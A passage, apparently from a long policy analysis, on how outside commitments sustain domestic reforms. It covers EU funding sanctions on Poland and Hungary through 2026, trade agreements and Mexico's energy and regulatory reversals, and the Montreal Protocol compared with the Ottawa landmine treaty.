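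The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The other members never voted on sanctions because one refusal was enough to block them, and the Polish and Hungarian governments had promised to protect each other.

In December 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that avoided this problem. It allows governments to suspend EU money by qualified majority if breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. The Commission also used conditions attached to other funds, including the loans and grants that the EU created after the Covid-19 pandemic. The main measures over courts and corruption were these:

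| Measure | Sum | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Poland: daily fine over judicial discipline, November 2021 to June 2023 | €1 million a day, halved in April 2023; about €557 million in total | Poland closed the Disciplinary Chamber in 2022, but its successor is also disputed |
| Poland: blocked recovery and cohesion funds | Up to €137 billion | The Commission cleared the way for payment in February 2024, after a change of government |
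| Hungary: cohesion funds blocked over judicial independence | About €10.2 billion | The Commission released the money in December 2023, after a law strengthened the judges' own council |
| Hungary: cohesion funds suspended over corruption, December 2022 | €6.3 billion | The EU released €4.2 billion in October 2026, after a change of government |

Poland refused to pay its fine, so the Commission deducted it from the country's EU funds. The body that replaced the Disciplinary Chamber still includes many judges nominated by the politically chosen council. *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists* (Harper, 2026) reports that President Karol Nawrocki appointed one of them to lead the body in July 2026.

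Withholding EU funds influenced the PiS government more than fines did. In early 2023 it passed a new law on judicial discipline to obtain the recovery funds, but its ally, President Andrzej Duda, sent the law to the Constitutional Tribunal, which did not rule on it before that year's election. Hungary's 2023 judicial law did take effect, and the Commission then released the €10.2 billion one day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked accession talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, and the European Parliament sued it over the decision.

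So withheld money bought partial, often formal, concessions from the governments that had made the changes. Larger reversals came only after voters replaced them.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority in the election of 12 April 2026, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. After years of economic stagnation, Magyar had promised to recover the frozen EU funds, which gave him a concrete way to explain what corruption cost. Orbán also had other troubles, including high inflation in 2022 and 2023 and a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Nobody has separated the effect of the funds from the effects of these other causes.

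On 29 May the Commission and the new government agreed terms for releasing €16.4 billion. Hungary's main commitments were to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, strengthen the national anti-corruption body, revise procurement law and phase out the trusts through which Orbán's government had placed universities and other public assets under its allies' control (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). Hungary also had to meet 27 "super milestones" and more than 100 other targets, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*, and announced at the end of August that it had met them.

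In October, the EU lifted the funding curbs it had imposed on Hungary over corruption in 2022, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). About €2.1 billion of the original €6.3 billion had already expired, so Hungarians lost that money permanently. About €2 billion more remained blocked over asylum, child protection law and academic freedom, issues the Hungarian government promised to settle by the end of the year.

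Because Tisza held two thirds of the seats, its government could meet in a few months conditions that Orbán's had left unmet for more than three years. If another party wins as decisively, the new rules will be no harder to reverse than the old ones were in 2010. The Commission wants further work on the courts, corruption and transparency, according to Pester Lloyd's *EU fordert weitere Rechtsstaatsreformen in Ungarn* (2026).

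### Poland's blocked restoration

Donald Tusk became Poland's prime minister in December 2023, leading a coalition that had promised to restore independent courts. About two months later, the Commission cleared the way for EU funds based on a government plan rather than enacted laws. This rewarded voters for changing the government, but it also gave up most of the EU's financial leverage before the reforms were complete. PiS-backed presidents have since blocked the main bills. Parliament needs a 60 per cent majority to override a veto, and Deutschlandfunk's *Polnischer Präsident Nawrocki stoppt Reform für Unabhängigkeit der Justiz* (2026) notes that Tusk does not have one.

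In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill to let judges choose the judge members of the national council again, calling it plainly unconstitutional and warning that the government could use it to exclude judges it disliked. Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister, explained in Rzeczpospolita's *„Żurek jest do odstrzału”* how the government got around the veto. Judges put forward their own candidates, and parliament then approved them under the existing PiS law. The council has new members, but because the law is unchanged, a future majority could go back to choosing them itself without passing a new law.

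The dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal has been far more serious. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of irregular appointments. Parliament elected eight new judges in 2026, but Nawrocki accepted the oaths of only three, according to Gândul's *Ce este „Curtea Constituțională” din Polonia*. The other five took their oaths in parliament, and the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former PiS deputy justice minister, would not let them work. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in October that Poland's president had no power to question parliament's choice.

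On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she had suspended Święczkowski. Police surrounded the building, and Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) describes his supporters cutting through the fence with a power tool. He and the opposition called it a coup. A disciplinary panel of the tribunal later suspended him for a year, according to Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026).

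Several former presidents of the tribunal supported the change of leadership. But ABC News' *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reported that the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, which accepts the need to reverse the PiS changes, called the legal basis for the suspension doubtful. Such doubts make restoration difficult. Tusk's government has refused to publish the tribunal's rulings since 2024 because it regards the body as unlawful, and if PiS wins the 2027 election, its government could do the same to the newly constituted tribunal.

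The remaining outside pressure comes mainly from the European Court of Human Rights. In 2023, in a case brought by the former president Lech Wałęsa, it told Poland to repair its system of judicial appointments, and it put similar complaints on hold. The hold expired on 23 November 2026, and the court resumed work on about 1,600 cases, according to its *End of adjournment in Polish “rule-of-law” cases* (2026). Adevărul's *„Ne confruntăm, așadar, cu un adevărat Armaghedon* reports Żurek's estimate that compensation could exceed €12 million, which is far less than the Commission released in 2024. Tusk's government would have to pay it, while President Nawrocki can veto its bills. A bill on the status of the disputed judges had been waiting for his signature since 9 November.

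### What researchers found about reforms after entry

*After conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) compared infringements of EU law and found that virtually all the new members did better than virtually all the old ones during the new members' first four years in the EU, although many scholars had expected them to abandon their reforms after joining. Sedelmeier suggested that the new members were more sensitive to criticism and had built up the capacity to legislate while preparing to join. But infringement data mainly cover whether a country adopts and applies specific EU laws, and EU law said little about how to appoint judges, so a government could score well while taking control of its courts.

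*Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) combined governance statistics for many countries with expert interviews and opinion polls, and found at most a slowdown in reform after countries joined the EU. Levitz and Pop-Eleches argued that new members still depended on EU aid and trade and had closer contact with the West, which made up for the loss of the membership incentive. A companion study of Bulgaria and Romania, *Monitoring, Money and Migrants*, also found no systematic backsliding, and no significant difference from the countries that had joined in 2004.

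Their data ended before Orbán's government had done much, so the studies could not have detected the most important reversals. Their argument about aid also looks weaker now. Hungary and Poland depended heavily on EU money, but the EU did not withhold large sums over the courts until more than a decade after Orbán took power. Kartal (2016), in *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe*, used data on 27 post-communist countries from 1995 to 2012 and found substantial reversals in control of corruption in most of those that had joined the EU. The findings may differ partly because Kartal covered a longer period and partly because the subject was narrower, since corruption control can decline while elections remain free.

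Sedelmeier (2012), in *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, examined why some institutions last by studying the gender equality bodies that five new EU members had set up before joining. An institution was safe if the governing parties still agreed with it. Otherwise, it survived only where a veto player (someone whose consent the government needed) could block the change.

His explanation fits the courts well, even though gender equality bodies threaten politicians much less than judges do. Orbán faced no veto player in 2010, and PiS had a president from its own side in 2015. Romania's government faced a hostile president in 2018, who delayed Kovesi's dismissal until the Constitutional Court overruled him. But vetoes protect whatever rules are already in force, and in Poland they now protect the PiS changes against a government that wants to reverse them.

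Antoaneta Dimitrova, a political scientist at Leiden, argued in a working paper (2007) that after joining the EU, a new member may reverse a rule it adopted to satisfy the EU, ignore it, or support it with further rules and habits until it becomes normal practice. In *The new member states of the EU in the aftermath of enlargement*, Dimitrova (2010) called rules that exist only on paper "empty shells". She offers a framework more than a measurement, so her work does not show how many rules ended up this way. Hungary's Integrity Authority comes close to being an empty shell. Orbán's government created it in 2022 to recover EU money, but it had to rely on other state bodies to act on what it found, and strengthening it was one of the commitments in the 2026 deal.

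A 2020 LSE blog article found that reforms to protect minorities had lasted better than reforms to control corruption. In Romania, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Estonia, parties that favoured minority rights kept pressing governments after EU entry. Corruption hurts nearly everyone a little, so it rarely gives rise to a party devoted to fighting it. Romania is a partial exception, because the Save Romania Union, founded in 2016 mainly to fight corruption, entered parliament that year and later joined governing coalitions.

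## Economic reforms tied to trade agreements

The European Union had the most influence over Poland and Hungary before they joined. A trade agreement can keep its influence for longer, because its main benefit, low tariffs in a partner's market, continues every year and the partner can withdraw part of it after a breach. Governments have used such agreements to protect both tariff cuts and reforms less related to trade, such as ending a state monopoly. Mexico's tariff cuts survived a deep recession in 1995, but later governments reversed its 2013 energy reform and closed its independent regulators.

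### How a trade agreement protects a reform

A government that cuts tariffs on its own can raise them again at any time. If it promised the cut in a trade agreement, foreign companies that lose sales can complain to their own government, which can bring a case before a panel. If the panel finds a breach and the government keeps the higher tariff, the other country may raise tariffs on goods worth roughly what its companies lost, usually choosing goods whose producers have political influence. Those producers, who had no part in the original dispute, then press their government to back down.

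Trading partners can retaliate quickly. In November 1996 the United States put extra tariffs on corn brooms for three years to protect its broom makers. About two weeks later Mexico raised its duties on eight American products, including wine, Tennessee whiskey and wooden furniture. *Foreign Trade Barriers*, a report by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, called Mexico's response excessive, but a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) ruled for Mexico in February 1998. The United States dropped the broom tariffs that December.

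Enforcing a trade agreement can also take many years. NAFTA required the United States to let Mexican trucks deliver goods in its border states from December 1995. The American government accepted applications but put off deciding on them, citing safety. A panel ruled against the United States in 2001, Mexico retaliated in 2009, and the two governments settled in 2011.

Domestic exporters have a reason to defend the rule even before a foreign government complains, because any retaliation would hurt them. A trade agreement therefore raises both the foreign penalty L and the domestic cost K in the earlier calculation.

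### Growth after joining the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for most of the world, replaced an older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in 1995. In *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, Tang and Wei (2008) tested whether promises made on joining either one helped developing countries. They published a shorter version in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2009.

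The study used annual data from 1981 to 2003 and left out rich countries and members of the oil cartel OPEC. It compared how growth changed after entry in countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with how it changed in developing countries that did not join in those years.

The rules of entry made it possible to separate countries that joined on demanding terms from those that joined on easy ones. Until the end of 1994, a former colony of a GATT member could join under Article XXVI 5(c) if its former ruler sponsored it, without negotiating or promising much reform. Eighteen countries did so from 1990 onwards. Any other applicant had to satisfy the existing members, who could block its entry and often asked for changes well beyond tariffs, such as an end to price controls. For countries that joined between 1995 and 2001, the median time from application to entry was 71 months.

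| | Demanding terms | Easy entry |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that grew faster after joining | 18 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Countries where private investment took a larger share of output after joining | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
| Average rise in that share by the third year | About 18% | About 3%, which could be chance |

Across both groups, growth was about 2.4 percentage points higher relative to other developing countries in the year before entry, and it stayed high for four more years. The countries with demanding terms accounted for all of the lasting gain. Tang and Wei estimated that these countries' economies ended up about 20 per cent larger as a result.

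Tang and Wei tested whether outside commitments matter more where government is weak. They counted the commitments in the entry documents of 15 countries that joined the WTO from 1995, and compared the counts with World Bank ratings of regulation and the rule of law. The median was 27, and China had by far the most, at 147. Commitments were associated with a larger rise in growth in badly governed countries, so Tang and Wei concluded that an outside commitment can partly substitute for good government. However, only nine of the 15 countries counted as badly governed, which is a small sample for that conclusion.

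One obvious objection is that governments already set on reform are the ones that choose to join. Their growth might then have risen anyway. Tang and Wei had several answers:

- Growth rose after a country applied, faded, and rose again as entry approached. Governments choose when to apply, but the date of entry depends largely on other members. Mexico, for example, was the last to reach terms with China.
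- A statistical model of which countries join found no significant sign that this choice explained the results.
- Before entry, the countries that joined had grown in much the same way as those that did not.

These answers weaken the objection but do not eliminate it. Fourteen of the 25 countries with demanding terms were former communist economies, while the easy-entry group consisted of former colonies, so the groups differed in more than their terms. The growth effect was smaller in the other 11 countries. Many of the former communist countries also signed agreements with the European Union in the 1990s, and the study could not separate the effect of those agreements from the effect of the entry terms.

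The larger gap for durability is that Tang and Wei measured growth rather than whether the reforms lasted. They looked for a record of how closely each country had kept its promises and found none. The WTO's ability to enforce such promises has also weakened since the study. Its appeal body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can now stall the result by appealing.

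### Mexico's import rules in two crises

Mexico's currency collapsed in 1982 and again in December 1994, and both times the country struggled to pay its foreign debts. Between the two crises, Mexico joined GATT in 1986, and NAFTA, with the United States and Canada, took effect in January 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA, Mexican Trade Policy, and U.S.-Mexico Trade* compares the two crises.

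| | 1982–83 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Mexico's output | 0.6%, then 4.2% | 6.2% |
| New import restrictions | Licences required for all imports, higher tariffs, currency controls | Higher tariffs, with free-trade partners exempt |
| Fall in American exports to Mexico | 34%, then 23% | 11% |

The export figures probably overstate what NAFTA did. Half of Mexico's manufactured exports came from assembly plants that used imported parts, mostly to make goods for the United States. Those plants kept buying American parts regardless of demand from Mexican consumers. Mexico had also opened its economy years before NAFTA, cutting the share of imports that needed a licence from 100 per cent in 1982 to 22 per cent by the end of 1988.

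The tariff rises are better evidence, because the same government in the same crisis treated countries differently depending on whether they had a free trade agreement with Mexico. In 1995 Mexico raised tariffs on textiles, clothing and footwear from 20 to 35 per cent and applied quotas, according to USTR, but only for countries without such an agreement. GATT membership gave those countries little protection, because Mexico had promised GATT members only to keep tariffs under ceilings well above its normal rates. Mexico later imposed temporary tariffs of up to 35 per cent on clothing, lasting until April 2026, and again exempted its free-trade partners, according to *Mexico announces steep tax increase on textile imports* by IADS, an association of department stores.

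President Carlos Salinas, who negotiated NAFTA, seems to have wanted this kind of protection. Most economic models predicted that the agreement would raise Mexico's income by only 1 to 3 per cent, because tariffs were already low. *The Political Economy of Mexico's Entry into NAFTA* (Tornell and Esquivel, 1997) argued that this gain was too small to explain Salinas's effort, and suggested that he wanted to force his successors to continue his reforms.

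Farming was the hardest sector to open because the governing party, the PRI, relied on rural votes and won many of them through the network that handed out farm protection. In 1988 Salinas received 77 per cent of the vote in the most rural areas and 34 per cent in the most urban. A later president would be tempted to postpone the opening indefinitely, so NAFTA fixed a timetable of up to 15 years. Mexico removed its last tariffs on American maize and beans on schedule in January 2008, despite farmers' protests.

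Tornell and Esquivel expected exporters and foreign investors to become strong enough during those years to defend open trade themselves, by funding friendly politicians or the opponents of hostile ones. They saw an early sign of this in 1995, when American companies with investments in Mexico lobbied for a rescue and the country received about $50 billion in credit lines and loan guarantees within weeks. The same kind of policy feedback protected airline deregulation, but in Mexico the defenders included foreign companies.

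### The energy reform and the independent regulators

In 2013 President Enrique Peña Nieto's PRI and the conservative PAN amended the constitution to end the state's monopoly over oil and gas, which dated from 1938, and to let private companies compete in generating electricity. The reform strengthened two energy regulators, the CNH for oil and gas and the CRE for electricity and fuel markets. Another amendment that year created an independent competition commission, Cofece, and an independent telecoms regulator, the IFT.

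Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing opponent of the energy reform, became president in December 2018. He stopped auctioning oil rights. In 2021 he changed the law so that the grid would take electricity from the state power company ahead of cheaper private plants, but Mexican judges suspended the change.

By then the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) had replaced NAFTA. The United States complained in July 2022 that Mexico was favouring its state energy companies over American ones, and Canada made a similar complaint. Neither country asked for a dispute panel. Washington wanted Mexico's help with migration, which probably made it reluctant to take the dispute further. The United States did request one over Mexican restrictions on genetically modified maize, a large American export, and won in December 2024. Mexico withdrew the restrictions within about two months.

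In June 2024 López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies won two thirds of the lower house but fell about three seats short in the Senate. They could amend the constitution only after a few opposition senators crossed over in August and September. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, restored the state power company's priority that October, and a 2025 law reserved at least 54 per cent of generation for it. The USMCA did little to prevent these changes because its energy chapter recognises Mexico's right to change its constitution and laws on the subject, though other chapters still forbid discrimination against foreign companies.

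A separate amendment in December 2024 abolished the independent regulators. Sheinbaum complained that they "simply attacked the public companies" and wasted public money instead of fighting monopolies (BNamericas, *Sheinbaum defends change of regulatory regime in Mexican energy sector*). The Mexican lawyers Carreño, López and colleagues (2025) report in *Cartels 2025* that critics saw a political motive, because Cofece had resisted López Obrador's energy policies. But the regulators had few results to win them public support. Banking, telecoms and many other industries were still highly concentrated, as the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Overhaul of its Antitrust Policy and Enforcement* acknowledges.

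The treaty did change what replaced Cofece and the IFT. López Obrador's bill would have moved their powers into government ministries. According to the Wilson Center, trade partners and other experts warned that this would violate the USMCA, which requires each country to have a competition agency and an independent telecoms regulator. Mexico News Daily's *Economy Minister* reports that legislators changed the bill to provide for a "technically independent" body, and that the deputy economy minister, Vidal Llerenas, thought this made an American or Canadian complaint unlikely. Article 18.17, the telecoms clause, requires a regulator to be independent of the companies it oversees. A ministry could hardly have met that requirement, because the Mexican government owns telecoms companies.

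A July 2025 law created Mexico's new competition body. Baker McKenzie's *Mexico* describes it as a decentralised agency under the Ministry of Economy. Its predecessor, Cofece, was outside the federal administration, according to EY's *Reforms to the Federal Economic Competition Law*. The new telecoms regulator is part of the government's digital agency. AméricaEconomía's *Analysts deny that Mexico's new antitrust body is sufficient to comply* (2024) reported doubts that such arrangements would satisfy the treaty, but neither partner had brought a case by late 2026.

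The treaty had no comparable clause protecting the energy regulators. Mondaq's *Mexican independent regulatory agencies in the energy sector to be absorbed* warned that politicians might influence oil and gas decisions once the CNH lost its independence. Yet the CRE's replacement is also promised technical independence within the energy ministry, though the treaty did not require it. The competition and telecoms clauses may therefore have given Mexico's regulators little more than a separate legal form.

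### The 2026 review

The USMCA expires in 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. At their first formal review, on 1 July 2026, Mexico and Canada wanted another 16 years, but the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The refusal triggers annual reviews until 2036, according to National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*. Any member can also leave on six months' notice, though the United States had not given notice. In October, Mexico's President Sheinbaum said that talks were continuing without a deal and that her priority was lower American tariffs, according to Xinhua's *Trade deal with U.S., Canada still in effect* (2026). Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) described the agreement as still fully in effect in late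 November, but warned that companies might hesitate to invest.

President Trump had already imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on Mexican and Canadian cars and 50 per cent on metals, in breach of the agreement. Japan Today's *U.S. declines to extend North American trade deal* reports that his negotiators want North American cars to contain 50 per cent American parts and materials to qualify for duty-free trade. Mexico had limited power to retaliate. In 1996 the United States bought about 83 per cent of Mexico's exports, while Mexico bought about 9 per cent of America's, and the imbalance is still large. The agreement therefore constrains Mexico far more than the United States, and Mexico chose not to answer the 2025 tariffs with its own.

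The tariffs also give Mexico less reason to follow the agreement, because a Mexican carmaker that already pays an American tariff has less to lose if Mexico breaks another rule. The yearly reviews, however, give Washington regular chances to demand changes in Mexican law. Washington could ask for independent energy regulators, but the demands reported by mid-2026 mostly concerned where companies make cars and other industrial goods.

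### What partners can measure and punish

Trade partners defend rules best when a breach costs their own companies a measurable amount of money. Exporters can see a tariff at the border, and their lost sales give a basis for retaliation. When a Mexican regulator loses its independence, shipments continue and Mexican consumers bear most of the harm. China's entry into the WTO followed the same pattern. China's promises covered judicial review and transparent government as well as trade, but one of the first American complaints, in 2004, concerned tax rebates for Chinese chipmakers, which China agreed to end.

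A treaty can protect a domestic rule if it includes a way to check compliance and a penalty for whoever breaks the rule. The USMCA lets the United States investigate a single Mexican factory for denying workers the right to choose their union, and withhold tariff benefits from its goods. The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao. That August, with outside observers present, workers voted out their labour contract, and the following February they chose an independent union. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also uses trade limits to support rules that are not about trade. Mexico's competition clause has no equivalent to the factory investigations, so a trade partner would have to prove that an agency lacks independence and then show what that cost its companies.

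## The ozone and landmine treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended most production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It bars members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and no country has ever left it. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans antipersonnel landmines, has no material penalty for leaving, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026. Penalties explain only part of the difference. Some large companies also stood to profit from the ozone rules, and the five countries that left the landmine treaty feared an invasion.

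### How the Montreal Protocol works

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up to this layer and destroy ozone there. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

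Each member of the Montreal Protocol must cut and eventually end its production and consumption of each group of chemicals by set dates. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking millions of refrigerators. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened the schedule as evidence of ozone damage grew, and rich countries stopped production for almost all uses at the start of 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

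Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, or import from them products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and companies would have no reason to move their factories there.

China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

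The members can also tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers without asking national parliaments to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. These "adjustments" bind every member, normally six months after the UN circulates them, under a clause quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The changes agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all members from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

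Russia tested the ozone treaty in 1995, when it told the other members that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They limited its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and made foreign aid depend on a plan with set dates for closing its factories. The factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

### The Protocol in American law

The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. Congress then wrote a phase-out into the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which passed the House by 401 to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10. Under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must speed up the American schedule if the protocol's members speed up theirs, and where the act and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. A decision the members made in Copenhagen could therefore apply to American factories without another vote in Congress.

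In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the treaty members' later decisions on how to grant exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, were not law that American courts could enforce. It ruled this way partly because it doubted that Congress could give such power to an international body. American courts do enforce the schedule, because a statute requires the EPA to follow it.

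After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, two of them tried to undo the phase-out a few months before the final deadline. Tom DeLay, the third-ranking Republican in the House, introduced a bill to repeal the act's limits on CFCs, and John Doolittle of California proposed delaying the ban until 2000. Sceptics disputed the science at a House subcommittee hearing in September 1995. Arizona had already passed a law allowing companies to make CFCs within the state, although federal law still forbade it.

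Neither bill reached a vote on the House floor. Three weeks after the hearing, Molina and Rowland won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, which hurt the sceptics' case. President Clinton would probably have vetoed repeal. The sponsors' larger problem was that the chemical industry did not want it, because companies had spent heavily on substitutes that a return of cheap CFCs would have undercut. Repeal would also have put the United States in breach of the protocol, though foreign governments never had to threaten a penalty.

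### Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced the ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2015 the EPA tried to restrict some HFCs under a section of the Clean Air Act that lets it decide which substitutes companies may use. Two manufacturers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued.

In August 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against the EPA by two votes to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, reasoned that a company that had already switched from a CFC to an HFC had finished replacing the ozone-depleting chemical, so the EPA could not order it to switch again. The dissenting judge thought that "replace" could also cover each later use of the substitute. The 1990 law had allowed faster phase-out schedules for the original chemicals, but under this ruling it did not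 let the EPA make companies give up substitutes they had already adopted because those substitutes harmed the climate.

By then the protocol's members had agreed to cover HFCs. The amendment they adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 requires rich countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and poorer countries to follow later. The first Trump administration never sent the amendment to the Senate, although 13 Republican senators asked it to in 2018. Congress instead passed a domestic law with the same 85 per cent cut, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The act was part of a large spending and pandemic relief bill, and Congress had also used a large spending bill to repeal the swaps rule in 2014.

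The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 to 27 in September 2022, and the United States ratified it that October. American producers had a commercial reason to want ratification even though the domestic law was in place, because from 2033 members may not trade HFCs with countries that have not accepted the amendment.

In October 2025 the Trump administration proposed loosening a 2023 rule that restricted HFCs in certain kinds of equipment. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) sets out the final version, published on 26 May 2026. The rule uses global warming potential, which compares the warming from a gas with that from the same weight of carbon dioxide.

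| Use | Rule of 2023 | Rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket refrigeration | Limit of 150 or 300, depending on the system | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold storage warehouses | Limit of 150 or 300 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cooling equipment for making semiconductors | Restrictions from 2026 or 2028 | Restrictions from 2030 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Deadline for installing them | No deadline |

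The EPA put the savings at about $56 million a year, or roughly 16 cents per American. It called the AIM Act "inherently inflationary" but did not change the national cuts in production and consumption, since the act requires them. The restrictions on equipment were easier to change because under the act the EPA "may" impose them but doesn't have to. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* notes that several industry groups had petitioned against the 2023 rule and challenged it in court. Environmental lawyers challenged the new rule on 20 July in NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026).

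Opponents of the new rule get little help from the Kigali Amendment, because it limits the total amount of HFCs and leaves each country to decide which equipment may contain them. The limit still constrains the EPA, which acknowledged that prices will rise for everyone else if supermarkets keep using HFCs while supply shrinks. HARDI, the refrigerant distributors' association, expects the extra demand to lead to new restrictions (*EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions*, 2026).

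### Why the chemical producers supported the rules

For about a decade after Molina and Rowland's paper, CFC producers resisted regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, scaled back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of new American rules seemed to fade. In 1986 an industry coalition changed its position and backed international limits on the growth of CFCs.

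American CFC producers had several reasons to support international limits. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, was pushing the EPA towards further rules. If regulation was coming, the producers wanted it to bind their European competitors too. CFCs were also a cheap commodity that made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. Substitutes would sell for several times the price, and few companies had the laboratories to develop them.

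During the CFC phase-out, the EPA gave production rights to the existing American producers based on their past output. New competitors could not enter the shrinking market, and scarcity raised prices. In 1989 Congress took back part of the producers' gain with a tax on CFCs, which also gave the Treasury some financial interest in the system.

In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive rejected three senators' request to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not justify it. A panel of scientists then reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop. Regulation and science forced the change, and the prospect of selling substitutes made it much easier for DuPont to accept.

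The same split appeared over HFCs. Honeywell and Chemours, a company spun off from DuPont, held patents on newer refrigerants and joined the 2017 case on the EPA's side, against competitors that sold the older ones. As with the airlines after 1978, the companies that had invested under the new rules came to defend them. With ozone, this happened largely because the protocol set a date after which customers worldwide would need replacements.

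### How air samples exposed illegal production

A producer that secretly breaks the rules avoids the cost of switching to other chemicals. CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so its concentration should have fallen steadily after production ended in 2010. Stations around the world measure it. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. The pattern suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

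The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the gas back along the winds, using measurements from stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They estimated that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Old foam and refrigerators could not plausibly have released so much, so somebody was making CFC-11 again.

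Emissions understate production because most of the gas stays trapped in the foam for years. The protocol's technical experts thought factories might have made between 40,000 and 70,000 tonnes a year.

China at first reported only small amounts, but it inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal workshops and promised better monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a foam company for ten months. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen back to about 5,000 tonnes, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their recent level. The other members did not impose trade penalties. Public exposure seems to have been enough, probably because the government had already said publicly that production had ended, and it had little to gain from protecting small illegal factories.

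The evidence is incomplete, because eastern China accounted for only 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise and few stations could have detected production in places such as India, Africa or South America. But scientists in Korea and Japan could check a foreign country's compliance without its permission, whereas no inspector could check a Mexican regulator's independence that way.

### The Ottawa Convention

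Campaigners began pushing for a ban on landmines in the early 1990s because mines keep killing farmers and children long after wars end. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty. He kept the talks out of the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block agreement. Photographs of Diana, Princess of Wales, in an Angolan minefield drew worldwide attention in January 1997, and 122 states signed that December. Governments finished the treaty faster by going ahead without Russia, China, India or the United States.

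Members of the landmine treaty promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which a person's presence or touch sets off. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They report to each other every year. The treaty provides for fact-finding missions but has no standing inspectors, trade limits or fines.

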